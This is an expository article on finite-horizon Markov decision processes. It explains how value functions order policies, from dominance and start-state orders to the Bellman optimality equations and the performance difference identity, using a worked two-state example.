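# How value functions order policies in finite-horizon Markov decision processes, and how the reward function fixes that order

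## Finite-horizon decision processes, policies and value functions

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, an agent observes the state of a system, chooses an action and receives a numeric reward. The system then moves, partly by chance, to its next state. In the finite-horizon version, the agent acts a fixed number of times and stops. Control engineers, operations researchers and economists use the model under different names. In computer science, it is the foundation of reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards how to act.

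A policy for such a process specifies an action for every state at every step. Which of two policies collects more reward on average can depend on the starting state. The value function of a policy gives its average total reward from each state, and comparing value functions orders the policies. For fixed dynamics and a fixed number of steps, this order depends only on the reward function.

Most of the vocabulary dates from the 1950s. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) used "policy" for a sequence of decisions and "optimal policy" for the one that does best by a criterion chosen in advance. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, trace the phrase "Markov decision process" to Bellman in 1957. Ronald Howard's 1960 book, based on an MIT dissertation, added an algorithm that improves a policy iteratively. Martin Puterman published a textbook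 in 1994, and Cambridge University Press scheduled a new one by Puterman and Timothy Chan, *Markov Decision Processes and Reinforcement Learning*, for 2026.

### The parts of the model

Bellman (1957) wrote *A Markovian Decision Process* with a factory machine in mind. The machine makes one item after another, and each time it may produce a good item, produce a defective one or break down. The probabilities of these outcomes depend on how many items it has made since someone last inspected each possible source of trouble. These counts are the state. The actions are to continue production, inspect or replace parts, and costs are negative rewards.

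The general model has a finite set of states and, for each state s, a finite set of available actions. The transition probability P_t(s' | s, a) is the chance that the system is in state s' at step t + 1 if the agent takes action a in state s at step t. The reward r_t(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking that action in that state at step t. The horizon H is the number of steps, which run from t = 1 to t = H. The environment is every part of this model except the reward function.

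"Markov" means that transition probabilities and rewards can depend only on the current state and action. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the modeller chooses what the state includes. Bellman's counts, for example, contain exactly the part of the machine's past that is relevant to the next breakdown.

In many applications the reward also depends on the next state. When only expected rewards matter, one can replace such a reward by its mean. In an example by Puterman and Chan, an action gives a reward of 5 if the system stays where it is (probability 0.8) and −5 if it moves (probability 0.2), so its expected reward is 3. A reward for the final state can likewise be averaged and added to the reward for the last step.

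### A two-state example

A process with two states and two steps is enough to show most of what matters about the order. Its transitions come from an example in *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011). The number x lies strictly between 0 and 1.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | x | 1 |
| 1 | b | 1 | 1 or 2, with probability 1/2 each |
| 2 | (no choice) | 0 | 1 |

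Action b gives a larger immediate reward than action a, but it has a 50% chance of leading to state 2, where the next step is wasted. This risk matters only if another step remains.

### Policies, histories and returns

A decision rule assigns an action to each state at one particular step, and a policy is a sequence of H decision rules, one per step. In the example, the only choices are the actions in state 1 at steps 1 and 2, so there are four policies, aa, ab, ba and bb, each named by its two choices in order. The number of policies grows quickly with the size of the problem. With 10 states, 3 actions in each and 5 steps, there are 3^50 policies, about 7 × 10^23.

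These policies are deterministic. A randomized rule instead gives each action a probability, such as 0.3 for a and 0.7 for b. A policy can also depend on the history, which at step t is the record s_1, a_1, s_2, …, s_t of states and actions so far. Such a history-dependent policy may choose differently in the same state after different histories. In the example, it could take b at step 2 if the system began in state 2 and a if it began in state 1, which none of the four policies can do.

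Puterman and Chan point out that the sequence of states need not be a Markov chain under a policy with memory, because "Markov" in the model's name describes how the system responds to actions and does not restrict how the agent chooses them. The storage needed for such a policy grows exponentially with the horizon. Here, "policy" without an adjective will mean one whose rules depend only on the current state and step. The optimality equations imply that this restriction does not lower the best achievable value.

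The return is the sum of the rewards along one run of the process. Suppose the agent follows bb from state 1. If the system moves to state 2, the second step gives no reward and the return is 1. If it stays in state 1, the return is 2. Bellman noted in 1954 that when outcomes are random, it generally makes no sense to speak of maximizing the return, so one has to agree on some average of it. The usual choice is the expected return, which is well defined because a policy and a start state determine the probability of every history. That probability is the product of the transition probabilities along the history, multiplied by the action probabilities if the policy is randomized.

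A standard value function records only the mean return, so it ranks a safe policy and a risky one equally whenever their means are equal. An agent who maximizes the mean return is indifferent between a sure $100 and a coin toss for $200 or nothing. Puterman and Chan's counterexample is a football coach, who may take a gamble when the team is behind near the end of a game but avoid the same gamble when it is ahead. Other objectives can account for risk. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025), for example, considers the variance of the return as well as its mean.

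### Why the steps remaining matter

The best action in a state can depend on how many steps remain. MIT's lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes* (2024) give an example in which an agent can reach a reward of 5 in one step or a reward of 100 in two. From the same state, the agent should head for the 100 with two steps left and take the 5 with one step left.

Shen (2026), in *Markov Decision Processes*, works through a less obvious case on a grid of nine cells. Any move made in cell 3, a corner, pays 1, and any move made in cell 6, directly below it, costs 10. With one step left, all four moves in cell 3 are equally good. With two steps left, moving down is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, while pushing up against the edge of the grid, and so staying in the corner, is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. (The 0.9 is a discount factor, which shrinks later rewards.)

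So a finite-horizon policy needs a separate rule for each step. Policies that repeat one rule throughout, such as aa and bb, are called stationary, and they are better suited to an infinite horizon, where the number of steps remaining never changes. Over an infinite horizon, however, a reward of 1 at every step and a reward of 2 at every step both add up to infinity (MIT notes), so comparing the sums does not reveal which is better. Discounting is one standard fix. Finite sums do not need it, and every sum below is undiscounted unless stated otherwise.

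### Values and the backward recursion

Fix a policy π. Its value function V_t(s) is the expected sum of rewards from step t to the end, when the system is in state s at step t and the agent follows π:

V_t(s) = E[ r_t(s_t, a_t) + … + r_H(s_H, a_H) | s_t = s ]

A policy's value function is a table with one number for each state and step. When there are several policies, a superscript identifies the policy, as in V_t^π(s). The action value Q_t(s, a) is the expected sum of rewards if the agent takes action a in state s at step t, even if π prescribes a different action, and follows π from step t + 1 on.

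One could compute these numbers by listing every possible run, but there are far too many. Course notes from WPI (2025), the Worcester Polytechnic Institute, put the number of runs at (states × actions)^H, which for 10 states, 3 actions and 5 steps is 30^5, or 24.3 million. It is much quicker to start at the end. After the last step there is nothing left to collect, so V_{H+1}(s) = 0 in every state. Then, for t = H, H − 1, …, 1, compute

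Q_t(s, a) = r_t(s, a) + Σ_{s'} P_t(s' | s, a) V_{t+1}(s')

V_t(s) = Q_t(s, π_t(s))

where π_t(s) is the action that π prescribes. If π randomizes, V_t(s) is instead the average of the action values, weighted by the probabilities π gives to the actions.

The first equation splits the sum of rewards into the current reward and all later ones. Because the process is Markov, the expected total reward from s' onward does not depend on how the system reached s', so the single number V_{t+1}(s') serves for every history that ends in s'. ENS Lyon's *Finite Horizon MDPs and Backward Induction* (2025) gives the amount of computation as proportional to H times the square of the number of states. For the process with 10 states and 5 steps, this is about 500 multiplications instead of 24.3 million runs.

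Take policy ab in the two-state example, with x = 0.8. At step 2 the agent takes b in state 1 and has no choice in state 2, and nothing follows:

V_2(1) = 1 and V_2(2) = 0

At step 1 the agent takes a in state 1, which pays 0.8 and keeps the system there. From state 2 it collects nothing and the system returns to state 1:

V_1(1) = 0.8 + V_2(1) = 1.8

V_1(2) = 0 + V_2(1) = 1

The action values show the effect of departing from the plan. Taking b in state 1 at step 1, and then continuing with ab, gives Q_1(1, b) = 1 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 1.5, the average of the earlier returns 2 and 1. This is less than the 1.8 from taking a. At step 2, b has the higher value, with Q_2(1, b) = 1 and Q_2(1, a) = 0.8.

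Simulation, the alternative to the recursion, estimates a policy's value by running the policy many times and averaging the returns. The ENS Lyon notes use a general inequality about averages to derive a sufficient number of runs when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For a two-step process, the formula gives about 74,000 runs to get within 0.01 of the true value with 95 percent confidence. One run would be enough for ab, since every run from state 1 returns exactly 1.8, but the bound has to cover every policy. Simulation is useful when there are too many states to tabulate.

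### Words for orders

A value function is a table, so comparing two policies means comparing two tables, and one may be higher in some entries and lower in others. "Better" and "best" are then ambiguous, and Weng defines more precise terms.

The notation π ≿ π' means that π is at least as good as π'. The relation is a preorder if every policy is at least as good as itself and if π ≿ π'' whenever π ≿ π' and π' ≿ π''. The agent strictly prefers π to π' if π ≿ π' holds and π' ≿ π does not, and is indifferent if both hold. If neither holds, the two policies are incomparable. A preorder is total (Weng calls it "complete") if it has no incomparable pairs, and partial otherwise. The relation is called a preorder because different policies often tie, which an order in the strict mathematical sense does not allow.

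Suppose someone compares flats by rent and distance from work, and ranks one flat above another only if it is no worse on either count. A cheap flat far from work and an expensive one near work are incomparable. If only these two are on offer, both are undominated, meaning that no other flat is strictly preferable. Neither is greatest, because a greatest element must be at least as good as every other. A third flat, cheaper than the first and nearer than the second, would be the greatest.

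Any finite collection has an undominated element. A search that keeps moving to a strictly preferable element must eventually stop, because transitivity prevents it from returning to an earlier one. This argument doesn't establish that a greatest element exists unless the preorder is total, in which case the two notions coincide. Weng reserves the word "optimal" for a greatest element and warns that a partial relation may not have one. Dominance, the usual relation between policies, compares their values state by state and leaves some policies incomparable. Yet in a finite-horizon process it always has a greatest element, although the definition of a preorder doesn't guarantee one.

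## How value functions order policies

A policy π dominates a policy π' if its value is at least as high in every state at every step:

V_t^π(s) ≥ V_t^π'(s) for every state s and every step t = 1, …, H

Dominance is a preorder. Every policy dominates itself, because each of its values equals itself. If π dominates π' and π' dominates π'', then each value of π is at least as large as the matching value of π', which is at least as large as that of π'', so π dominates π''. Two different policies dominate each other when their tables of values are identical, as for policies on Shen's grid that differ only in the last move made in the corner.

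If π dominates π' and has a higher value in at least one place, then π strictly dominates π'. In *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, Mansour and Singh (2013) use the same condition to define "better" for policies in infinite-horizon processes. They call two policies equivalent when their values are equal in every state.

### The order in the two-state example

With x = 0.8, the backward recursion gives the four policies these values:

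| Policy | V_1(1) | V_1(2) | V_2(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| ab | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| ba | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| bb | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

The table omits V_2(2), which is 0 under every policy.

Policy ab has the highest value in every column, tied with bb in two of them, so it dominates the other three policies. Policy ba has the lowest value in every column, so the other three dominate it. In state 1 at step 1, aa is worth 1.6 and bb 1.5, but in each of the other two columns aa is worth 0.8 and bb 1. Neither dominates the other, so they are incomparable. A diagram of the order, with better policies higher up, is a diamond with ab at the top, aa and bb side by side in the middle, and ba at the bottom.

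Incomparable policies are not equally good. One randomized policy takes a at step 1 and, if the system is in state 1 at step 2, chooses a or b with equal probability. Its values are 1.7, 0.9 and 0.9, so it strictly dominates aa. If aa and bb were equally good, the randomized policy would also have to be better than bb. It is not, because its 1.7 is more than bb's 1.5 but its 0.9 is less than bb's 1.

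### Where incomparable pairs come from

Mansour and Singh prove that two policies are always comparable if they differ in only one state. Their proof is for infinite-horizon discounted processes, but a similar argument works for a finite horizon if the policies differ in only one state at one step.

Suppose π and π' agree everywhere except in state s at step t. Their values are identical after step t. At step t their values can differ only in s, by the difference between the values of the two actions they take there. Before step t both policies take the same actions, so each value is the same reward plus the same weighted average of the next step's values. That average cannot fall when the values in it rise, so the policy with the better action in s at step t dominates the other.

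Raising the values at later time steps never lowers the values at earlier ones. *Dynamic Programs on Partially Ordered Sets* (2023) builds an abstract theory on this key property. It represents each policy as an order-preserving map on a set of possible values. The set can have any partial order, such as the one that compares value functions state by state.

An incomparable pair must therefore differ in at least two choices, with one change raising values and another lowering them. Changing aa to ab replaces a with b at step 2 and raises all three values by 0.2. Changing ab to bb replaces a with b at step 1, which lowers V_1(1) by 0.3 and leaves the other two values unchanged. Compared with aa, bb is therefore 0.1 lower in V_1(1) and 0.2 higher in the other two values. Policies that differ in both choices can still be comparable, as ab and ba are, because ab has the better action at each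 step.

In larger processes, two policies are usually incomparable. Suppose a process has one step and ten states, each with two actions that give different rewards. A policy's value in a state is the reward for its action there, so one policy dominates another only if it has the better action in every state where they differ. The 1,024 deterministic policies form 523,776 pairs, of which only 58,025, about 11 percent, are comparable. The same problem arises in the last step of a longer process, where some policies are incomparable whenever at least two states each have actions with unequal rewards.

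The size of a difference in value has no effect on dominance. If one policy's value is 100 higher than another's in nine states and 0.01 lower in the tenth, the two policies are still incomparable.

### Which step's values to compare

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual definition in reinforcement learning, that one policy is better than or equal to another if its expected return is at least as great in all states. This is unambiguous when the process has no fixed end and each policy uses the same rule at every step, because a state then has the same value whenever the system enters it. With a finite horizon, the value of a state also depends on the step, which the definition does not mention.

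One way to order policies is to compare their values at step 1 only. Under this order, called first-step dominance here, π is at least as good as π' if V_1^π(s) ≥ V_1^π'(s) for every state s. Weng's 2011 definition amounts to this when the horizon is finite, since it compares the expected rewards of whole policies from each initial state. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) likewise calls a policy optimal if it has the lowest expected cost from every starting state, and its definition covers the finite-horizon criterion.

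The other reading compares values at every step, and it follows from a different way of modeling the same process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes two equivalent finite-horizon models. In one, the system can revisit a state. In the other, each step has its own copy of the state set, so the system never visits the same copy twice. With separate copies, "in all states" means in every state at every step, so the usual definition becomes dominance.

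Dominance and first-step dominance agree in the two-state example. A system that starts in state 2 collects nothing and reaches state 1 with one step left, so V_1(2) always equals V_2(1), and the step-1 values include every value that can differ between policies. The two orders differ if state 2 leads back to itself instead of to state 1. V_1(2) is then 0 under every policy, so first-step dominance depends only on V_1(1) and ranks all four policies, from best to worst, as ab, aa, bb, ba. Dominance still leaves aa and bb incomparable, because aa has the higher value in state 1 at step 1, but at step 2 it is worth 0.8 there and bb is worth 1.

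The difference matters if an agent might take over a plan partway through. In the modified example, aa is better than bb over the whole plan from state 1, but an agent that starts in state 1 with only the last step left would do better with bb's rule.

### Comparing from a single start

Many problems have a known start state, such as the starting position in chess. If the system starts in state s_0, one can rank policies by the single number V_1(s_0). This start-state order is total because any two real numbers can be compared.

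In the example, the policies rank ab, aa, bb, ba when the agent starts in state 1. When it starts in state 2, ab and bb tie at 1, and aa and ba tie at 0.8, because the agent has no choice at step 1, so only the second letter of a policy's name affects its value.

The start can also be random. Let μ(s) be the probability that the system starts in state s. The expected return of π is then

Σ_s μ(s) V_1^π(s)

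a formula that *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) uses to combine a policy's values in different states. Ranking policies by this number also gives a total order.

Each of the three relations implies the next. If π dominates π', it also first-step dominates π', because the step-1 values are part of the table. If π first-step dominates π', its expected return is at least as high from every start distribution, because the weights μ(s) are never negative. Conversely, if π's expected return is at least as high from every start distribution, π first-step dominates π', because a distribution can put all its weight on one state. RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem* describes these single-state starts as a kind of basis for all the others. A comparison from one start distribution does not imply first-step dominance. For example, aa ranks above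 bb from state 1, but bb is better from state 2.

Moving from dominance to a start-state order can turn a strict preference into a tie or rank two policies that were incomparable, but it cannot reverse a strict preference. The policy ab never ranks below another policy, whatever the start distribution.

### States that a policy never reaches

A strict preference can become a tie when two policies differ only in situations that never arise. Starting from state 2, bb ties with ab for the best return even though bb takes the worse action in state 1 at step 1, because the system is in state 2 at that step. First-step dominance also compares returns from state 1, so it ranks ab strictly higher.

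First-step dominance can also miss mistakes. Suppose that, under the original dynamics, state 2 has a second action, which has reward −1 and also leads to state 1. Two versions of ab both take the original action in state 2 at step 1, but at step 2 the first would take the original action there and the second would take the new one. Neither version ever reaches state 2 at step 2, because state 2 leads to state 1 and action a stays in state 1. Both therefore have step-1 values of 1.8 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, so they tie under first-step dominance and from every start. Only dominance separates them, since V_2(2) is 0 for the first version and −1 for the second.

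| Order | Values compared | Total? | Choices that can affect the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | V_t(s) for all states and steps | Usually not | All of them |
| First-step dominance | V_1(s) for all states | Usually not | Those the agent can face from some start state |
| Start-state order | V_1(s_0), or its average over starts | Always | Those the agent can face from the given start |

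Game theorists draw a similar distinction. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and it can include foolish moves in parts of the game that play never reaches. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such moves. Grand-Clément compares it to uniform optimality, the notes' term for being best from all start distributions at once rather than from a given one.

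Whether unreached states should count depends on how much one trusts the description of the problem. If the start state is certain and the agent follows its plan without error, the careless version of ab loses nothing. If the agent takes b by mistake at step 1, it has a 50% chance of reaching state 2, where the careless version loses 1 unit of reward.

### What the weights add

Averaging over start states makes the order total, but it requires a weight for each start state, which neither the environment nor the reward function specifies. In the example, aa is ahead of bb by 0.1 in state 1 and behind by 0.2 in state 2, so aa has the higher average only if μ(1), the probability of starting in state 1, is above 2/3. With equal weights, bb averages 1.25 and aa 1.2. With μ(1) = 0.9, bb averages 1.45 and aa 1.52.

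| Probability of starting in state 1 | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 0 | ab and bb tied, then aa and ba tied |
| Between 0 and 2/3 | ab, bb, aa, ba |
| Exactly 2/3 | ab, then aa and bb tied, then ba |
| Above 2/3 | ab, aa, bb, ba |

The rewards and transition probabilities are the same in every row. Apart from the ties at probability 0, the weights decide only the comparison that dominance leaves open. With weights, the size of each difference also matters, since the threshold of 2/3 comes from the ratio of 0.1 to 0.2.

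Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) discuss tasks that continue indefinitely in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. They write that comparing policies by their values in every state gives only a partial order, while an explicit objective, such as a weighted average of the state values, allows a comparison of any two policies. If the weights are arbitrary, someone has to supply them to the agent, as with the reward. Naik and colleagues object to using the start distribution as weights in such tasks, because the agent may never see its start states again. This objection has much less force when the horizon is finite and every run begins afresh. For tasks that end, they treat the sum of rewards over an episode as the natural objective.

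The weights often make no difference to which policies are best. Grand-Clément notes that if every state has a positive probability of being the start, a policy that is best on average is also best from each state separately. The Bellman equations guarantee that some policy π* is best from every state. Suppose another policy has the same average value as π*. Its value cannot exceed that of π* in any state, so its shortfall in each state is zero or positive. The weighted sum of these shortfalls is zero because the averages are equal, so with positive weights every shortfall must be zero. This argument does not extend to lower-ranked policies, and the order of aa and bb does change with the weights.

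A start distribution puts no weight on later steps, so averaging over it does not penalize the careless version of ab. We can instead average over both states and steps, as if an agent might take over at any step. If all the weights are positive, the resulting order is total and keeps every strict preference in the dominance order. Equal weights on the three columns of the original table give ab 1.27, bb 1.17, aa 1.07 and ba 1. The person who sets the problem again chooses the weights.

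Problems with several rewards have the same structure. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir whose operators want to produce power, supply irrigation water and avoid floods. Each policy then has one value per objective. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A weighted sum of the objectives turns this partial order into a total one. If start states take the place of objectives, Pareto dominance becomes strict first-step dominance, and the weighted sum becomes the average over starts. However, with a single reward function some policy is best from every start state, whereas when objectives conflict, usually no policy is best on all of them.

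### Different orders in the literature

These distinctions explain why authors can appear to contradict each other. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* and Naik and colleagues call the order of policies partial, while Hayes and colleagues state that value functions give a complete ordering when there is a single objective. Hayes and colleagues define a policy's value as an expected sum of rewards from a given distribution of initial states. Their statement is correct for that number but not for the whole value function, as aa and bb show.

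Weng's *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) distinguishes between one policy being preferable to another from a given initial state s and being preferable from every initial state. The distinction is needed because the paper also studies a quantile-based criterion, under which the best policy can depend on the initial state.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, rank policies only by the value of the start state. They study whether a designer can find rewards that produce a desired ordering of policies, and they argue that specifying only the best policy is often not enough. On a grid with a goal and a fire, "reach the goal as quickly as possible" does not distinguish between two failures, walking into the fire and standing still, although a designer may care a great deal about the difference. The designer's ordering may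 be partial, and the rewards can then rank the remaining pairs either way. Start-state values can always be compared, so the resulting ranking is total even if the designer considers some policies incomparable.

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, take a position between these two. Their processes have a finite horizon, but what happens next may depend on the entire history, so the current observation alone may not determine the value of continuing. They call a policy optimal if no other policy does better from any attainable history, meaning one that has positive probability under at least one policy. If the two-state process always starts in state 1, the comparison excludes a start in state 2 but includes state 2 at step 2, which an agent could reach by taking b. The careless version of ab is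 therefore not optimal under their definition, even though it has the highest possible return from the start.

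## The Bellman equations and why a best policy exists

In the two-state example, neither aa nor bb dominates the other, but ab dominates both. More generally, for any two policies in a finite-horizon process, some policy is at least as good as both in every state at every step. The order therefore has a greatest element, even if many pairs of policies below it are incomparable.

### Combining two policies

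Given two policies π and π', let σ be the policy that, in each state at each step, takes the action of whichever policy has the higher value there, or of either if they tie.

In state 1, aa has the higher value at step 1 and bb has the higher value at step 2, so the policy that combines them is ab, which takes a first and then b. From state 1, ab is worth 1.8, more than either aa or bb. The value of aa there is 1.6, which is based on taking a again at step 2. Switching to b at that step adds 0.2.

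The proof that σ dominates both policies works backward. After the last step, all values are 0. Suppose that at step t + 1, σ is worth at least as much as π and π' in every state. Now take a state s at step t and suppose π has the higher value there, so that σ takes π's action, a. Then

V_t^σ(s) = r_t(s, a) + Σ_{s'} P_t(s' | s, a) V_{t+1}^σ(s')

≥ r_t(s, a) + Σ_{s'} P_t(s' | s, a) V_{t+1}^π(s') = V_t^π(s) ≥ V_t^π'(s)

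The second line replaces σ's later values with π's, which are no higher. If π' has the higher value in s, the same argument works with π and π' exchanged. The claim therefore holds at step t, then at step t − 1, and so on back to step 1.

There are finitely many deterministic policies, so at least one of them, π, is undominated, meaning that no other is strictly better. Combining π with any other deterministic policy π' gives a policy σ that is at least as good as both. Since σ cannot be strictly better than π, the two have the same values, so π is also at least as good as π'. An undominated deterministic policy is therefore at least as good as every other deterministic policy. This argument requires that an agent can follow one policy in some states and a different policy in others, and that the combination is itself an allowed policy. It does not apply to flats, because a tenant cannot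 combine the rent of one flat with the location of another.

*On-line Policy Iteration with Policy Switching for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) calls this construction "policy switching" and applies it to any set of policies at once. Hussing, Kearns and colleagues (2024), in *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles*, call it "max-following" and use it to build on already trained policies. In one example, a policy that always moves left and a policy that always moves right each collect a total reward of at most 2, however long the episode lasts, but their combination collects 1 at every step. They also tested a version with estimated values on simulated robot arms, and in some tasks it succeeded where none of the original policies did.

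The combination of a few policies need not be optimal. Combining aa and ba cannot produce ab, because neither takes b at step 2. Even when the original policies contain all the right actions, the combination can fail to choose them. Hussing and colleagues describe a state where always moving right collects a tiny reward and then nothing, while always moving left or always moving up collects nothing at all. The combination therefore moves right, although a different mixture of the same three moves would collect H − 2. This happens because the combination chooses actions by comparing the policies' values, and each value measures only the return from following that same policy to the end.

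### The Bellman optimality equations

To find a best policy, one can compare actions instead, and value each action on the assumption that the agent will choose as well as possible afterward. This gives the Bellman optimality equations. Set V*_{H+1}(s) = 0 in every state, and for t = H, H − 1, …, 1 let

Q*_t(s, a) = r_t(s, a) + Σ_{s'} P_t(s' | s, a) V*_{t+1}(s')

V*_t(s) = max_a Q*_t(s, a)

These equations differ from the recursion for a fixed policy only in the second line, where the maximum over actions replaces the policy's action. The backward induction algorithm, also called value iteration, computes these values from the last step to the first. For each state at each step, it records an action that attains the maximum, and these actions form a policy π*.

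With x = 0.8, the calculation for the example has four lines:

| Step | State | Value of a | Value of b | Best action | V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | b | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | no choice | no choice | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 | 1 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 1.5 | a | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2 | no choice | no choice | – | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The result is ab. An agent that always took the largest immediate reward would choose b at both steps, since 1 is more than 0.8, and would lose 0.3 on average from state 1.

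When two actions tie for the maximum, an optimal policy can take either, so there can be several optimal policies, all with the same values. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) state in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* that a policy is optimal if and only if it takes a maximizing action in every state for every number of steps remaining.

### Why no other policy does better

The combination argument covered only deterministic policies without memory. The Bellman equations imply that π* is at least as good as every policy, including those that randomize or use the whole history.

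Let π be any such policy. After the history h_t = (s_1, a_1, …, s_t), it takes action a with probability π_t(a | h_t). Let U_t(h_t) be the expected sum of its rewards from step t on, given that history. The claim is that U_t(h_t) ≤ V*_t(s_t) for every history. After the last step both sides are 0. If the claim holds at step t + 1, then

U_t(h_t) = Σ_a π_t(a | h_t) [ r_t(s_t, a) + Σ_{s'} P_t(s' | s_t, a) U_{t+1}(h_t, a, s') ]

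≤ Σ_a π_t(a | h_t) Q*_t(s_t, a)

≤ max_a Q*_t(s_t, a) = V*_t(s_t)

The first inequality holds because each later value U_{t+1} is at most V*_{t+1}. The second holds because an average of several numbers cannot exceed the largest of them. So V* is an upper bound on the value of any policy.

The policy π* reaches this bound. It always takes a maximizing action, so its values satisfy the same recursion as V*, with the same terminal values of zero, and therefore equal V*.

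The two inequalities also show why memory and randomization are unnecessary. Q*_t(s_t, a) depends on the history only through the current state, so an action that is best after one history is best after every history that ends in the same state. The value of a randomized choice is an average of action values, so it can match the value of the best action only by choosing among actions that tie for best.

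### Where the proof uses expected values

The first line of the proof uses the linearity of expectation (the mean of a sum is the sum of the means) to separate the current reward from the later ones and summarize everything after the next state with a single mean. The proof leaves out rewards already collected because they would add the same constant to the value of every action.

Under other criteria, the best action can depend on past rewards. Suppose the agent wants to maximize the probability of a total of at least 2, and at the last step can take either a sure reward of 1 or a fair coin toss for 2 or nothing. If it has already collected 1, it should take the sure reward, which guarantees success, whereas the toss succeeds half the time. If it has collected nothing, only the toss can succeed. Adding the total so far to the state would let a policy distinguish these cases, but it can make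 the number of states much larger.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, asked which criteria dynamic programming can optimize exactly in a finite-horizon process without discounting. They proved that only the mean and a family of exponential averages qualify, even for algorithms that track the entire distribution of returns. For a random return G, the exponential average is

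(1/λ) log E[ exp(λG) ]

where a positive λ favors risk and a negative λ penalizes it. As λ approaches 0, the formula approaches the ordinary mean. It works with backward recursion because exp(λ(r + G)) = exp(λr) exp(λG), so a reward already collected multiplies every option by the same positive factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. The best policy can be different from the one for the mean. From state 1, ab returns 1.8 for certain, while bb returns 2 or 1 with equal probability. With λ = 5, the exponential average of bb is about 1.86, so an agent with that taste for risk prefers bb.

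*Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies an agent that makes k attempts and keeps only the best return. Solving this problem exactly is computationally hard even for k = 2, and so is just computing the exact value of a given policy. Good approximations can be found in time that grows polynomially as the permitted error shrinks.

When there are several rewards, the corresponding equations can have solutions that no memoryless policy attains, as Mifrani and Noll (2025) note in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*. Colaço Carr and colleagues derive similar recursive equations for some preferences that no reward function expresses, so numeric rewards are not always necessary.

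### The difference between two policies

The Bellman equations identify the best policy. A related formula, the performance difference identity, gives the gap between any two policies. It uses the advantage of an action, which is the amount gained by taking that action once instead of following a reference policy π', and returning to π' afterward:

A_t^π'(s, a) = Q_t^π'(s, a) − V_t^π'(s)

The identity says that the gap between π and π' is the expected sum of these advantages along the path that π takes:

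V_t^π(s) − V_t^π'(s) = E_π[ A_t^π'(s_t, a_t) + … + A_H^π'(s_H, a_H) | s_t = s ]

*Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) proves this form, which can start from any step, and credits an early version for discounted processes to Kakade and Langford in 2002. The proof is short. Under π, the advantage at step t has the same mean as

r_t(s_t, a_t) + V_{t+1}^π'(s_{t+1}) − V_t^π'(s_t)

We sum these expressions from step t to step H. The expected total of the rewards is V_t^π(s). Each later value of π' appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Since the value after the last step is 0, the only other term left is −V_t^π'(s). The expected sum is therefore V_t^π(s) − V_t^π'(s).

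We can check the identity on ab and bb, using bb as the reference and starting in state 1. At step 1, taking a and then following bb is worth 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, while taking b and then following bb is worth 1.5, so the advantage of a is 0.3. At step 2 both policies take b, whose advantage is 0. The advantages sum to 0.3, which matches the difference between the policies' values, 1.8 − 1.5.

For the incomparable pair aa and bb, the terms have opposite signs. With bb still as the reference, taking a adds 0.3 at step 1 and subtracts 0.2 at step 2.

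When the reference is an optimal policy, no advantage is positive. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) uses this case to write a policy's shortfall as an expected sum of losses V*_t(s) − Q*_t(s, a), one for each step. From state 1, the four policies have these losses:

| Policy | Loss at step 1 | Expected loss at step 2 | Total | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
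| ab | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| aa | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| bb | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| ba | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Taking action a in state 1 at step 2 lowers the expected return from that state by 0.2. Policy ba reaches state 1 half the time, so its expected loss from this mistake is 0.1. In general, the expected loss from a mistake is proportional to the probability that the policy reaches the state where it makes the mistake.

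The identity also limits how much reward an agent loses by using inaccurate values. Suppose an agent chooses actions using estimates of V* that are wrong by at most ε. Its estimate of each action's value is then also wrong by at most ε, so the action it picks is at most 2ε worse than the best one. Over H steps the total loss is at most 2εH, the worst-case bound in *A Bit of Freedom Goes a Long Way* (2025). With ε = 0.01 and H = 50, the bound is 1 unit of reward.

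### Improving a policy step by step

Suppose π differs from π' only by replacing some actions with others that have a positive advantage under π'. The advantage is 0 wherever the two policies agree, so every term in the performance difference identity is zero or positive, from every state and step. Therefore π dominates π', and it is strictly better because its value is higher wherever it replaces an action. *Lower Bounds for Policy Iteration on Multi-action MDPs* (2020) gives the same result for processes without a fixed end, under the name "policy improvement theorem".

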